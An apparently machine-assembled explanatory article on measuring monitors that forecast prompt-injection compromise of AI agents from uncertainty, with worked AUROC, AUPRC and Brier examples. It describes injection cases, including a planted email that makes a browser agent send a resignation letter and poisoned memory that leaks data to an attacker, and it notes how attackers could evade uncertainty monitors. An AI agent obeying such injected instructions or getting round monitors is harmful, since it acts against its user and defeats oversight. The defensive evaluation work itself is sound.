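# Detection lead time, AUROC, AUPRC, Brier score and calibration error for predicting agent compromise from uncertainty

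## Agents, compromise and uncertainty signals

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools in a loop. It reads a request, writes an action, sends it to a program such as a browser or mail client, and reads the result, then repeats these steps with new actions until the task is finished. Because the agent acts on what it reads, anyone who can add text to that material can try to steer it. For example, an agent asked to set up a holiday reply may open a stranger's email and follow the instructions in it.

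One proposed safeguard is to monitor the model's uncertainty while it works and raise an alarm when the uncertainty looks abnormal. Five metrics describe how well such an alarm works. Detection lead time is how long before the attacker's success the alarm is raised, in steps or clock time. AUROC and AUPRC measure how well the monitor's scores rank hijacked executions above safe ones. The Brier score and the expected calibration error compare predicted probabilities with what happened. All five are hard to interpret without specifying which event counts as the attacker's success and what the uncertainty score measures.

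### What a run looks like

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent loop into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch documents from a database, and it may reason in writing. It then generates a tool call, which names a tool and gives the arguments to pass to it. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result, called the observation, to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before writing more.

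One complete execution of a task is a run. In notation close to that of Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a run of n steps is the sequence

(s₀, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ, oₙ)

where s₀ is the starting state, aₜ the action at step t and oₜ the observation that follows it. The prefix hₜ is the part of the run up to and including step t. A live monitor only ever sees prefixes.

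In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) explain that the model's own probability distribution generates an agent's actions, while users, websites and databases generate its observations. An attack arrives in an observation, and the model's probabilities are a poor guide to text it did not write. When Oh and colleagues used the agent's model to score messages from a simulated user, the scores differed markedly from those of the model that had produced the messages.

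### A hostile email

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a browser agent that views pages, clicks and types inside the user's own browser. OpenAI built an automated attacker to test the agent, and The Decoder reported one exploit it found. The attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's CEO. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office message, the agent comes across the planted email, treats the instructions as authoritative, as CyberScoop put it, and sends the resignation.

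This is indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile instructions sit in third-party content that the agent fetches. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types them into the agent's input. Both work because a language model receives the developer's prompt, the user's request and third-party content such as an email as one stretch of text, divided only by textual separators. Ordinary programs have separate channels for commands and data. Wang and colleagues trace the vulnerability to this lack of isolation between inputs with different levels of trust. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise treats it as an architectural problem that a better system prompt will not remove.

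### Exposure, injection, compromise and harm

The resignation story contains four events, and it is easy to run them together.

Exposure begins when the email arrives in the inbox, where the agent can reach the hostile content. An agent that never opens the email is only exposed. Injection is the step at which the content enters what the agent reads, which happens here when the agent opens the email. Compromise is the first step at which the agent or its system does what the attacker wants, in this case when the agent sends the letter. Harm is the consequence in the world, when the CEO reads the letter and acts on it. If the mail server holds outgoing messages for a minute and the user cancels this one in time, the run contains a compromise but no harm.

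*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) shows how much the choice between labelling by injection and labelling by compromise matters. Wang put a unique marker string into every hostile payload and tracked it through 950 runs on five models. Injection, which Wang labels "Exposed", means that the marker appeared in a tool result, and it occurred in every attacked run. Wang counts a compromise when the marker appears in an outgoing tool call. Compromise ranged from 0 of 164 undefended runs on two Claude models to 53% on GPT-4o-mini. Wang's per-model figures cover 428 undefended attacked runs, and they imply that about 53 of these ended in compromise. Labelling by injection therefore gives 428 positive cases, compared with about 53 when labelling by compromise. A detector that only flags hostile text would look perfect under the injection label but would raise about 375 false alarms under the compromise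 label. The Claude runs alone contain no compromises, so the share of compromises a detector catches cannot be calculated for them.

The 375 runs in between, in which the agent was attacked but resisted, should have their own label. They are negatives for predicting compromise, because counting them as positive would credit a detector for warning about attacks the agent had already resisted. But grouping them with runs that were never attacked hides what the detector responds to. A signal may well react most strongly when the model considers a hostile instruction and rejects it. Labeling runs as clean, resisted or compromised, and reporting separate false-alarm figures for clean and resisted runs, would show whether it does.

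Task failure is also a different event from compromise, and a poor proxy for it. In Wang's memory-poisoning runs, the compromised agent still completes its task. It sends the requested report to the user's supervisor at step 2 and a second report, with the secret marker, to the attacker at step 3. Much of the research on agent uncertainty, including the experiments of Oh and colleagues, is about predicting task failure, and good results there do not carry over to attacks.

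Sometimes the step at which an agent was compromised is a matter of judgement. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies runs in which each action uses a legitimate tool in a plausible way, but the run as a whole drifts from what the user authorised. No single action reveals the drift, so someone has to decide at which step it began.

### Four ways to put a number on doubt

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position i it assigns a probability pᵢ(v) to every token v in its vocabulary, and the software picks one of them, xᵢ. Token entropy measures how widely the probability spreads:

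Hᵢ = −Σᵥ pᵢ(v) ln pᵢ(v)

If the email assistant assigns a probability of 0.97 to one name for its next tool and 0.03 to another, the entropy is 0.13 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If it assigns 0.5 to each, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options. A truncated list of tokens gives a usable approximation of the entropy. For example, *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of uncertainty in deceptive answers, stored the 50 most likely tokens at each position and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one.

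Mean negative log-probability ignores the alternatives and looks only at the m tokens that the model actually wrote:

L = −(1/m) Σᵢ ln pᵢ(xᵢ)

Perplexity is exp(L), the same information on another scale. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens at every position. Perplexity can also be computed over text that the model reads, where it measures how unusual the input is to the model. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) computes the perplexity of entries in security logs and flags the improbable ones as attacks. Perplexity reflects an agent's doubt about its next action only when it is computed over the agent's own output.

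An action contains many tokens, so a detector has to combine their uncertainties into one score. A sum grows with length, which makes every long action look uncertain. A mean avoids that but can hide uncertainty in the tokens that matter, because a call that sends an email has perhaps a few hundred tokens of ordinary prose and only a handful that name the tool and the recipient. A maximum uses only the most uncertain token, which may be a comma or another token that has little effect on what the action does.

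Stated confidence skips the probabilities. The monitor asks the model how likely its proposed action is to be right, gets back a number c between 0 and 1, and uses

u = 1 − c

as the uncertainty. Lin and colleagues summarise a literature in which these numbers tend to be high, round and overconfident, the more so over many steps. Under attack there is a further problem: the hostile text sits in the same context that produces the number.

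Disagreement across repeated samples uses the model's randomness. The monitor asks for the next action k times from the same prefix, groups equivalent answers, and computes

D = 1 − (size of the largest group) / k

If seven of ten samples propose saving the out-of-office message and three propose writing to the CEO, D is 0.3. Semantic entropy is a finer version that applies the entropy formula to the groups' shares, giving 0.61 nats here. Samples are grouped by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong to the same group. Actions are harder to group than sentences. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same result, while the same call may return different results once the environment has changed. The sampled actions must also remain proposals, because carrying out all ten would send the CEO three messages.

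| Signal | Needs token probabilities? | Extra cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Yes | Almost none |
| Mean negative log-probability, perplexity | Yes | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | No | One short answer |
| Disagreement across k samples | No | About k times the generation cost |

Many users cannot compute the signals that have a basis in probability theory and need little computation. Oh and colleagues note that most frontier models do not consistently provide token probabilities, and that repeated sampling takes too much computation to be practical over long runs. For a closed model, this often leaves only stated confidence, which has the weakest theoretical basis.

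### Doubt about a token is not the risk of a hijack

All four signals measure doubt about the next token or answer, not the probability that an attacker is in control. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, regardless of which action each one belongs to. An assistant that puts 0.97 on writing the resignation letter and 0.03 on the out-of-office message therefore has an entropy of 0.13 nats, the same as when the probabilities were reversed.

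Uncertainty may still be linked to compromise. When injected text contradicts the user's request, the model has two competing continuations, which should flatten its next-token distribution. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models in a simulated bank, on 576 combinations of user task, attacker's goal and attack type. In the models whose runs it plotted, hijacked runs did show higher entropy and lower log-probability than runs that kept to the user's task.

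The same experiment also gives the best reason for doubt. Depending on the model, 89% to 100% of hijacked agents called the attacker's tool in their first action after reading the injection. Qwen-2.5-14B's written reasoning showed no hesitation in about 66% of hijacked cases, and in about 6% it contained an objection that the agent then overrode. The size of the signal also differs between models. Gemma3-12B and LLaMA3-8B both fell to every attack, but mean entropy was 0.034 nats for Gemma3-12B and 0.373 nats for LLaMA3-8B, so a threshold that suits one is useless on the other.

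The timing of the signal makes this worse. Zhu and colleagues define their entropy over the tokens of the hijacked step, when the agent issues the malicious call, so any uncertainty mostly appears during the compromise itself. A monitor can still block the call if the software scores each call before executing it, but the lead time is zero steps.

Entropy also rises for reasons unrelated to attackers. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a model writing the word "At" with a probability of 0.252, which reflects a free choice of wording rather than doubt about the reasoning. Oh and colleagues make a similar point about actions. An assistant that may answer six emails in any order will rightly be uncertain about which to open. Predictive entropy performed near chance on the drifting runs of He and colleagues, where nothing looks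 odd locally. An attacker who knows about the monitor may also target the signal itself, and Oh and colleagues warn that adversaries could manipulate uncertainty thresholds to get past safety filters.

### From a raw signal to a forecast

To turn an entropy of 0.4 into a forecast, an evaluator needs some data with known outcomes and must make a few decisions, all before the final test.

*Confidently Deceptive* found that instructions to state falsehoods raised token uncertainty in some models and lowered it in others. Hijacks may also have mixed effects. The safe course is to use development data to decide whether high or low uncertainty indicates compromise, then keep that choice fixed, because making it on the test data would make a useless signal look better than chance.

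Next comes recalibration, which means fitting a map from raw scores to probabilities on held-out data. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the raw signal u:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·u + b)))

With invented values of a = 5 and b = −3, an entropy of 0.13 becomes a 9% probability of compromise and an entropy of 0.69 becomes 61%. A negative a would mean that lower entropy gives a higher probability of compromise. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any curve that never switches between rising and falling.

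If half the runs used to fit the map ended in compromise but only one in a hundred does in use, the probabilities will be far too high. Lin and colleagues describe a further problem specific to agents. Late steps look different from early ones, and only the longer runs reach them, so a map that fits at step 3 may be wrong at step 30. They define calibration separately for each checkpoint, so that overconfidence late in a run can't cancel out underconfidence early on. Their definition is for task success, but the same logic applies to compromise. The forecast is then a sequence of probabilities, one for each prefix hₜ, that a run not yet compromised will end in compromise.

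To act on the forecast, an operator fixes a threshold in advance. The alarm is the first step at which the signal crosses it. Counting whole runs, four rates describe the result:

- The true-positive rate is the share of compromised runs in which the alarm goes off.
- Recall is the same quantity under another name.
- The false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of runs without compromise in which it goes off.
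- Precision is the share of alarmed runs that are in fact compromised.

For lead time, an alarm that comes after the compromise is worth nothing, so a true-positive rate should state whether it includes late alarms.

The false-alarm rate per run can be much higher than the rate per step. If each step of a safe run had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, about 39% of safe runs of 50 steps would set off the alarm.

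Precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends heavily on the base rate, the share of runs that end in compromise. Anthropic reported that 23.6% of attacks succeeded against its Claude for Chrome browser agent without safeguards, over 123 test cases. It later reported 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, against a different, adaptive attacker. With these figures as base rates, a monitor with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would have a precision of about 83% in the unprotected case and 19% in the protected case. Both precision figures assume that every run is under attack. Most runs in ordinary use are not, so precision there is even lower.

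## Ten runs scored by rank: AUROC and AUPRC

The precision figures of 83% and 19% each apply to a single threshold. Changing the threshold changes recall, false alarms and precision. AUROC and AUPRC summarize performance across all thresholds, and ten invented runs are enough to calculate both by hand.

A monitor follows ten runs of an agent. None has been compromised by the end of step 5, when the monitor gives each run a probability of later compromise. Four of the runs are then compromised, so the base rate is 0.4.

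| Run | Forecast after step 5 | Outcome (1 = compromised later) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 |
| B | 0.85 | 0 |
| C | 0.75 | 1 |
| D | 0.65 | 1 |
| E | 0.45 | 0 |
| F | 0.35 | 0 |
| G | 0.30 | 1 |
| H | 0.25 | 0 |
| I | 0.10 | 0 |
| J | 0.05 | 0 |

AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every number in the middle column would change neither. The Brier score and the expected calibration error assess whether probabilities such as run A's 0.95 are fair. The table has no alarm times, so we can't calculate lead time from it.

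### Two routes to 0.792

The monitor raises no alarms when the threshold is above 0.95. At 0.95 it raises one, on run A. Each time the threshold drops to the next-highest forecast, the monitor flags one more run.

| Threshold | Run added | Compromised runs caught | False alarms | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.85 | B | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
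| 0.75 | C | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 0.65 | D | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 | E | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.6 |
| 0.35 | F | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.30 | G | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.571 |
| 0.25 | H | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | I | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.444 |
| 0.05 | J | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. It starts at the origin, climbs by 1/4 at each compromised run and moves right by 1/6 at each safe one. AUROC is the area under it. Each of the six moves to the right leaves a strip 1/6 wide below the curve, as high as the recall at that point:

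(0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 4.75 / 6 = 0.792

We can also compute AUROC without a curve, by counting the pairs of one compromised and one safe run in which the compromised run has the higher forecast. Four compromised runs and six safe ones make 24 pairs. Run A has the higher forecast in all six of its pairs, C and D in five each, and G in three. The total is 19 of 24, which is again 0.792.

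The two routes agree because the strip under a safe run is as high as the share of compromised runs that outrank it. Only A outranks B, so B's strip is 0.25 high. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, set this out for radiologists. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is also the quantity that the Wilcoxon statistic estimates, an established test of whether one group's values tend to exceed another's. For P compromised runs with scores sᵢ and N safe runs with scores sⱼ,

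AUROC = (1 / PN) Σᵢ Σⱼ [1(sᵢ > sⱼ) + ½ · 1(sᵢ = sⱼ)]

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The second term counts each tied pair as one half. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated 109 CT images on a five-point scale, which left 310 of the 2,958 pairs tied. Counting pairs gave an AUROC of 0.893, the same as the area under the ROC curve when straight lines join its points. Smooth curves fitted to the same ratings gave slightly higher values, up to 0.911, because a coarse scale doesn't capture all of the reader's ability to tell images apart.

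Ties are common with stated confidence because models tend to give round numbers. Suppose the monitor could only answer "high" for runs A to D and "low" for the rest. Fifteen pairs are now wins, eight are ties and one is a loss. With each tie counted as half a win, AUROC is (15 + 4) / 24, which happens to be 0.792 again. Counting the ties as wins would give 0.958, and counting them as losses would give 0.625. An evaluator who leaves tied runs in file order could therefore report a value anywhere in that range.

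A score unrelated to the outcome has an expected AUROC of 0.5, whatever the base rate. A small sample can land far from that by luck. Hanley and McNeil give a standard error for the area θ:

SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / PN

Here Q₁ is the probability that two random compromised runs both outrank one random safe run, and Q₂ is the probability that one random compromised run outranks two random safe runs. In the ten runs, Q₁ is 0.698 and Q₂ is 0.660, so the standard error is 0.15 and the lower end of a rough 95% interval is 0.50. A direct count gives a similar result. There are 210 ways to place four compromised runs among ten ranks, and in 18 of them compromised runs outrank safe ones in at least 19 of the 24 pairs, so a monitor that ranked runs at random would do this well about 9% of the time.

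An AUROC well below 0.5, in a sample large enough to trust, means that the signal carries information but tends to rank compromised runs below clean ones. Reversing the order of the ten runs would give 5/24, or 0.208. *Sequential Probabilistic Uncertainty Estimation for Parallel Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty predicted a wrong final answer, which is task failure and not compromise. Three agents solved the same mathematics problems and exchanged answers over several rounds. Two standard baselines computed from token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.357 and 0.392 with Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.649 and 0.659 with Qwen3-4B on the same problems. Reversing the Llama scores would give 0.643 and 0.608, but those values would be valid only if the direction had already been fixed on development data.

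AUROC also depends on which runs count as positive. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored agent sessions with detectors that used system calls and application records but no measure of model uncertainty. Their main labels count a session as malicious only if the attack had a visible effect. When they also counted attacks with no visible effect, AUROC fell by 0.081 to 0.179, depending on the detector and the evidence it used. Some of these added sessions had loaded a poisoned item but never used it, so the agent was exposed but not compromised.

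### Average precision on the same ten runs

The precision-recall curve uses the same ten thresholds, with precision on the vertical axis and recall on the horizontal. It always ends at full recall with precision equal to the base rate, here 0.4, because the monitor then raises an alarm on every run. Its starting point is undefined because, as *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) explains, precision before the first alarm is zero divided by zero.

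AUPRC is the area under this curve, and the usual way to compute it is average precision. In the notation of Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*,

AP = Σₘ (Rₘ − Rₘ₋₁) Pₘ

where Rₘ and Pₘ are recall and precision at the m-th threshold, counting down from the highest score. Only thresholds at which recall rises contribute. In the ten runs those are A, C, D and G, each worth a quarter:

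AP = ¼ (1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/7) = 0.747

So average precision is the mean, over the compromised runs, of the precision at the moment the monitor reaches each one.

In large samples, the average precision of a random ranking is close to the base rate, the usual chance level, because a random subset of runs contains compromised ones at that rate. Baygin and colleagues point out that a random ranking does better in small samples. With one positive and one negative, the base rate is 0.5, but the two possible orders have average precisions of 1 and 0.5, so the mean is 0.75. For four compromised runs among ten, the base rate is 0.4 and the mean over all orderings is 0.529. The monitor's 0.747 is therefore about 0.22 above chance, while comparing it with the base rate would give 0.35.

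Some software joins the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines and adds up the areas of the trapezoids. For the ten runs this gives 0.707, a little below the average precision, because each line starts from the lowest precision reached at the previous recall. For example, the line to C starts from B's precision of 0.5, whereas average precision uses only the value at C.

With coarse scores, the difference changes sign and grows. The monitor that outputs only "high" or "low" has two thresholds, with precision 0.75 at recall 0.75 and precision 0.4 at recall 1. Its average precision is 0.663. Connecting these points with straight lines, from an assumed starting precision of 1, gives an area of 0.80. The extra area is an artifact, because the monitor gives runs A to D the same score, and any random selection from those four has an expected precision of 0.75.

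*The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) describes an extreme case with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives. The curve has one real point, at recall 0.02 and precision 1. A straight line from that point to the end of the curve gives an area of 0.50. The paper's method interpolates the counts of true and false positives and recomputes precision at each step, which gives an area of 0.031. Straight lines are correct in ROC space because choosing at random between two thresholds can reach any point on the line between them, but precision doesn't change linearly along such a mixture. If a paper reports "AUPRC" without naming the interpolation method, readers can't tell which of these areas it reports.

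### The same ranking when attacks are rare

If we count each safe run ten times with the same forecast, there are 60 safe runs and still four compromised ones, so the base rate falls to 4/64, or 0.0625. The monitor still ranks runs as well as it did before.

Every pair becomes ten pairs, 190 wins out of 240, so AUROC stays at 0.792. Precision changes at every compromised run except A, which no safe run outranks:

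AP = ¼ (1 + 2/12 + 3/13 + 4/34) = 0.379

Average precision halves to 0.379, of which run A alone contributes 0.25, and its large-sample chance level falls from 0.4 to 0.0625. If A and B had swapped places, average precision would drop to 0.151, so when few runs are compromised, one lucky rank can account for most of the result. Baygin and colleagues also repeated negatives, starting with 100 positives and 100 negatives. When they repeated each negative 99 times, AUROC stayed at 0.866 and average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

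The cause is Bayes' rule. With a base rate π, a true-positive rate TPR and a false-alarm rate FPR,

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

If one run in 1,000 ends in compromise, 100 of every 100,000 runs are compromised. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 90 of them, but also raises an alarm on 999 of the 99,900 safe runs. Its precision is 90 / 1,089, or about 8.3%, so about eleven of every twelve alarms are false. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%.

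Precision measured on one dataset therefore can't be carried over to another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports an example from outside agent security, in which a detector had an average precision of 0.955 across two data pools where most items were positive, but 0.183 in a third pool with 10.5% positives. The formula predicted 0.177 from the third pool's base rate.

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) provide the closest evidence on agents in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Their detectors use the record of tool calls after a session has finished, so the results don't cover model uncertainty or early warning, but precision depends on the attack rate in the same way. A logistic regression on tool counts and simple behavioural features had an AUROC of 0.879. With the threshold set to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, its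 precision at a 2% attack rate was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. At a 0.1% attack rate, precision would be 0.004.

Precision also depended on the kind of safe run. The same regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of the benchmark's hard negatives, which are sessions without an attack that are difficult to tell from hijacked ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 against ordinary sessions alone and 0.039 against hard negatives alone. A reader therefore needs both the base rate and the mix of safe runs to interpret a precision figure. AUROC also depends on that mix, but not on how many safe runs there are.

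### The dispute over AUPRC

The argument for AUPRC is based on the rarity of attacks. Davis and Goadrich observe that when negatives vastly outnumber positives, a large change in the number of false positives barely moves the false-alarm rate. Precision changes much more because it compares false alarms with true ones. In the 1-in-1,000 example, doubling the false alarms shifts the ROC point by 0.01 and cuts precision from 8.3% to 4.3%. For this reason, *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) uses AUPRC as its main metric and also reports AUROC. Its detector looks for malicious employees, who are similarly rare.

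The choice between AUROC and AUPRC can change which monitor ranks higher. Davis and Goadrich prove that if one monitor's ROC curve lies on or above another's everywhere, its precision-recall curve does too. When the ROC curves cross, AUROC and AUPRC may rank the monitors differently. Their example has 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The first ranking places more than half of the positives near the top and has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514. The second has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPRC of only 0.038. The first is the better monitor for an analyst with time to read a dozen alerts.

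One objection to AUPRC is that its values can't be compared across datasets with different base rates. The ten runs gave 0.747 and 0.379 for the same ranking. Base rates differ far more across published evaluations. In the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied the share. If one of those papers reports a higher AUPRC than another, the difference may reflect only the proportion of attacks.

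Dividing by the base rate overcorrects. For the ten runs, the resulting ratio rises from 1.9 before the copying to 6.1 after it. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses this ratio and calls it an enrichment ratio. It is better to recompute every precision at a stated base rate with the formula above, and then average as usual. Abbasi and colleagues do this, following earlier work by Siblini and others. Their logistic regression has an average precision of 0.523 at a 10% attack rate, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%. Two detectors tested on different datasets can then be compared at the same assumed rate, provided that the attacks and the safe runs are of similar kinds.

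McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, go further and dispute that rarity is a reason to prefer AUPRC at all. They show that both areas average the false-alarm rate over the scores of the positive cases:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

The expectation is over t, the score of a random positive case. The false-alarm rates at the positive runs A, C, D and G are 0, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, so AUROC, which is one minus their mean, is 0.792. AUPRC divides each false-alarm rate by the share of all runs that score above t. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so false alarms there lower AUPRC more.

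Correcting one mistake at a time shows the effect. If a better monitor moved C above B, near the top, AUROC would rise to 0.833 and average precision to 0.830. If it instead moved G above F, further down, AUROC would again be 0.833, but average precision would reach only 0.771. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally. They argue that the two metrics differ in where in the ranking an improvement matters, and that the base rate alone does not settle that. They recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind and for cases where missing a positive would do great harm, and AUPRC where false positives are the main problem.

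They also describe a side effect of choosing models by AUPRC that matters when monitoring several kinds of task. When one group of cases has a much higher base rate than another, the correction that raises AUPRC most tends to be in the high-rate group. In simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing models by AUPRC improved the first group far more than the second, and in one set-up the second group's AUROC fell. An operator who selected a monitor this way could end up with one that works well for web browsing, where attacks might be common, but poorly for a rarely attacked task where a hijack would do more damage. The proof assumes well-calibrated scores in the low-rate group. On four real datasets the effect was milder, and the results were mixed where base rates were close.

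McDermott and colleagues searched the literature and found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better under imbalance, 167 of them without a citation. The claim is partly true, because precision-recall curves show the burden of false alarms that a ROC curve hides. The researchers accept this as a reason to show the curve, but deny that it makes the area under it a better way to choose between models. For agent compromise, their advice gives reasons to use either metric, since a missed hijack may do serious harm and a queue of alerts that nobody has time to read is also harmful.

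### Recall at a false-alarm rate someone can afford

An operator runs a monitor at one threshold, but AUROC and AUPRC average over many thresholds that no one would use. About 63% of the area under the ten-run ROC curve comes from false-alarm rates above 0.5, where the monitor would interrupt more than half of the safe runs. Both metrics should therefore be reported with the recall at the highest false-alarm rate the operator can accept.

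In the ten runs, recall is 0.25 with no false alarms, 0.75 with false alarms on one of the six clean runs, and 1 with false alarms on three of them. The "high or low" monitor has the same AUROC but detects no compromised runs if the operator allows no false alarms, because its first four alarms come at the same threshold and one of them, B, is false.

Abbasi and colleagues report a real case where the areas mislead. Besides the logistic regression, they tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta in which a language model reads the user's request and the agent's actions and judges whether the latest action serves some other goal. At a 2% attack rate, average precision was 0.089 for AlignmentCheck and 0.232 for the regression, which suggests a large gap. But at thresholds set to catch 80% of training attacks, both caught about 77% of the test attacks, with false-alarm rates of 17.3% for AlignmentCheck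 and 19.2% for the regression, so they perform about equally at that level of recall. The regression's advantage is among the highest scores, and it matters only to an operator willing to miss most attacks in exchange for fewer alerts.

Even a threshold fixed in advance may behave differently on the test set. A neural sequence model in the same study, also set to catch 80% of attacks, caught 68% in the test set. Evaluators should therefore report the measured false-alarm rate and recall rather than the intended ones.

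Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many safe runs. The example has only six, so the smallest rate above zero is 16.7%, and it cannot show recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. Even hundreds of safe runs leave some uncertainty. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, a text-based detector caught 76% of attacks and raised no false alarms on 825 sessions without a hijack, but the 95% upper bound on its true false-alarm rate is still about 0.4%. If one session in 1,000 were hijacked, a rate at that bound would mean a precision of only about 15%.

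## The same ten runs scored as probabilities: Brier score and calibration error

Halving the monitor's forecasts would leave AUROC unchanged, but an operator who would stop a run at a 95% chance of compromise might let it continue at 47.5%. The operator needs forecasts that are calibrated, meaning they match how often compromise occurs. About 95 of every 100 runs forecast at 95% should end in compromise. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration, while the Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking.

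The Brier score and calibration error both require probabilities, and a raw entropy in nats isn't one. Zhang and colleagues, who predict wrong answers rather than compromise, compute an uncertainty score that can be negative, so they report a Brier score only after Platt scaling. A score between 0 and 1 isn't necessarily a probability either. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) ranks alerts from ordinary network security tools and evaluates the ranking with AUROC, average precision and the Brier score. One of its risk scores maps five severity levels to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. These equal steps are a convention, not observed attack rates, so the Brier score partly reflects the choice of values.

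### From squared errors to a skill score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

BS = (1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the forecast for run i, and yᵢ is 1 if the run ended in compromise and 0 if it didn't. The score ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which a monitor gets if it forecasts 0 or 1 for every run and is wrong every time.

Run A had a forecast of 0.95 and ended in compromise, so it adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025. Run B had a forecast of 0.85 but stayed safe, so it adds 0.7225. The ten squared errors total 1.8, so the Brier score is 0.180. About two thirds of the total comes from B and G, the compromised run with a forecast of only 0.30.

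Whether 0.180 is good depends on how hard the runs were to predict. The usual reference is a forecaster that knows the base rate π and nothing else, and gives every run the same number. Its Brier score is π(1 − π), here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240. The skill score is the share of the reference score that the monitor removes:

skill = 1 − BS / BS_ref = 1 − 0.180 / 0.240 = 0.25

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the constant forecast, and a negative skill is worse than the constant forecast. Ten runs are too few to establish a skill of 0.25, because the monitor's squared error is on average only 0.06 lower than the constant forecast's, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.08.

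The monitor's skill also depends on the reference forecast, and nobody knows the test runs' base rate in advance. If an evaluator had used a base rate of 0.2 from older data, the constant forecast would score 0.280 and the monitor's skill would rise to 0.36. The test runs' own base rate gives the lowest Brier score of any constant forecast, so it is the safer reference to report.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the score for weather forecasts and also used an example with ten cases. It rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, and a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42. Brier added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those from the binary formula used here, which gives 0.095 and 0.21. The factor of two cancels in the skill score, which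 is about 0.55 either way, but it can mislead anyone who compares Brier scores from papers that use different versions.

### Why the true probability is the best report

Brier worried about forecasters who hedge, meaning that they report something other than what they believe because it earns a better score. His score removes the incentive. Suppose that a run has a true probability q of ending in compromise and the monitor reports p. The expected squared error is

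q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The monitor cannot affect the second term. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the true probability is the single best report. This property is called strict propriety. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives the general definition. A loss is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one.

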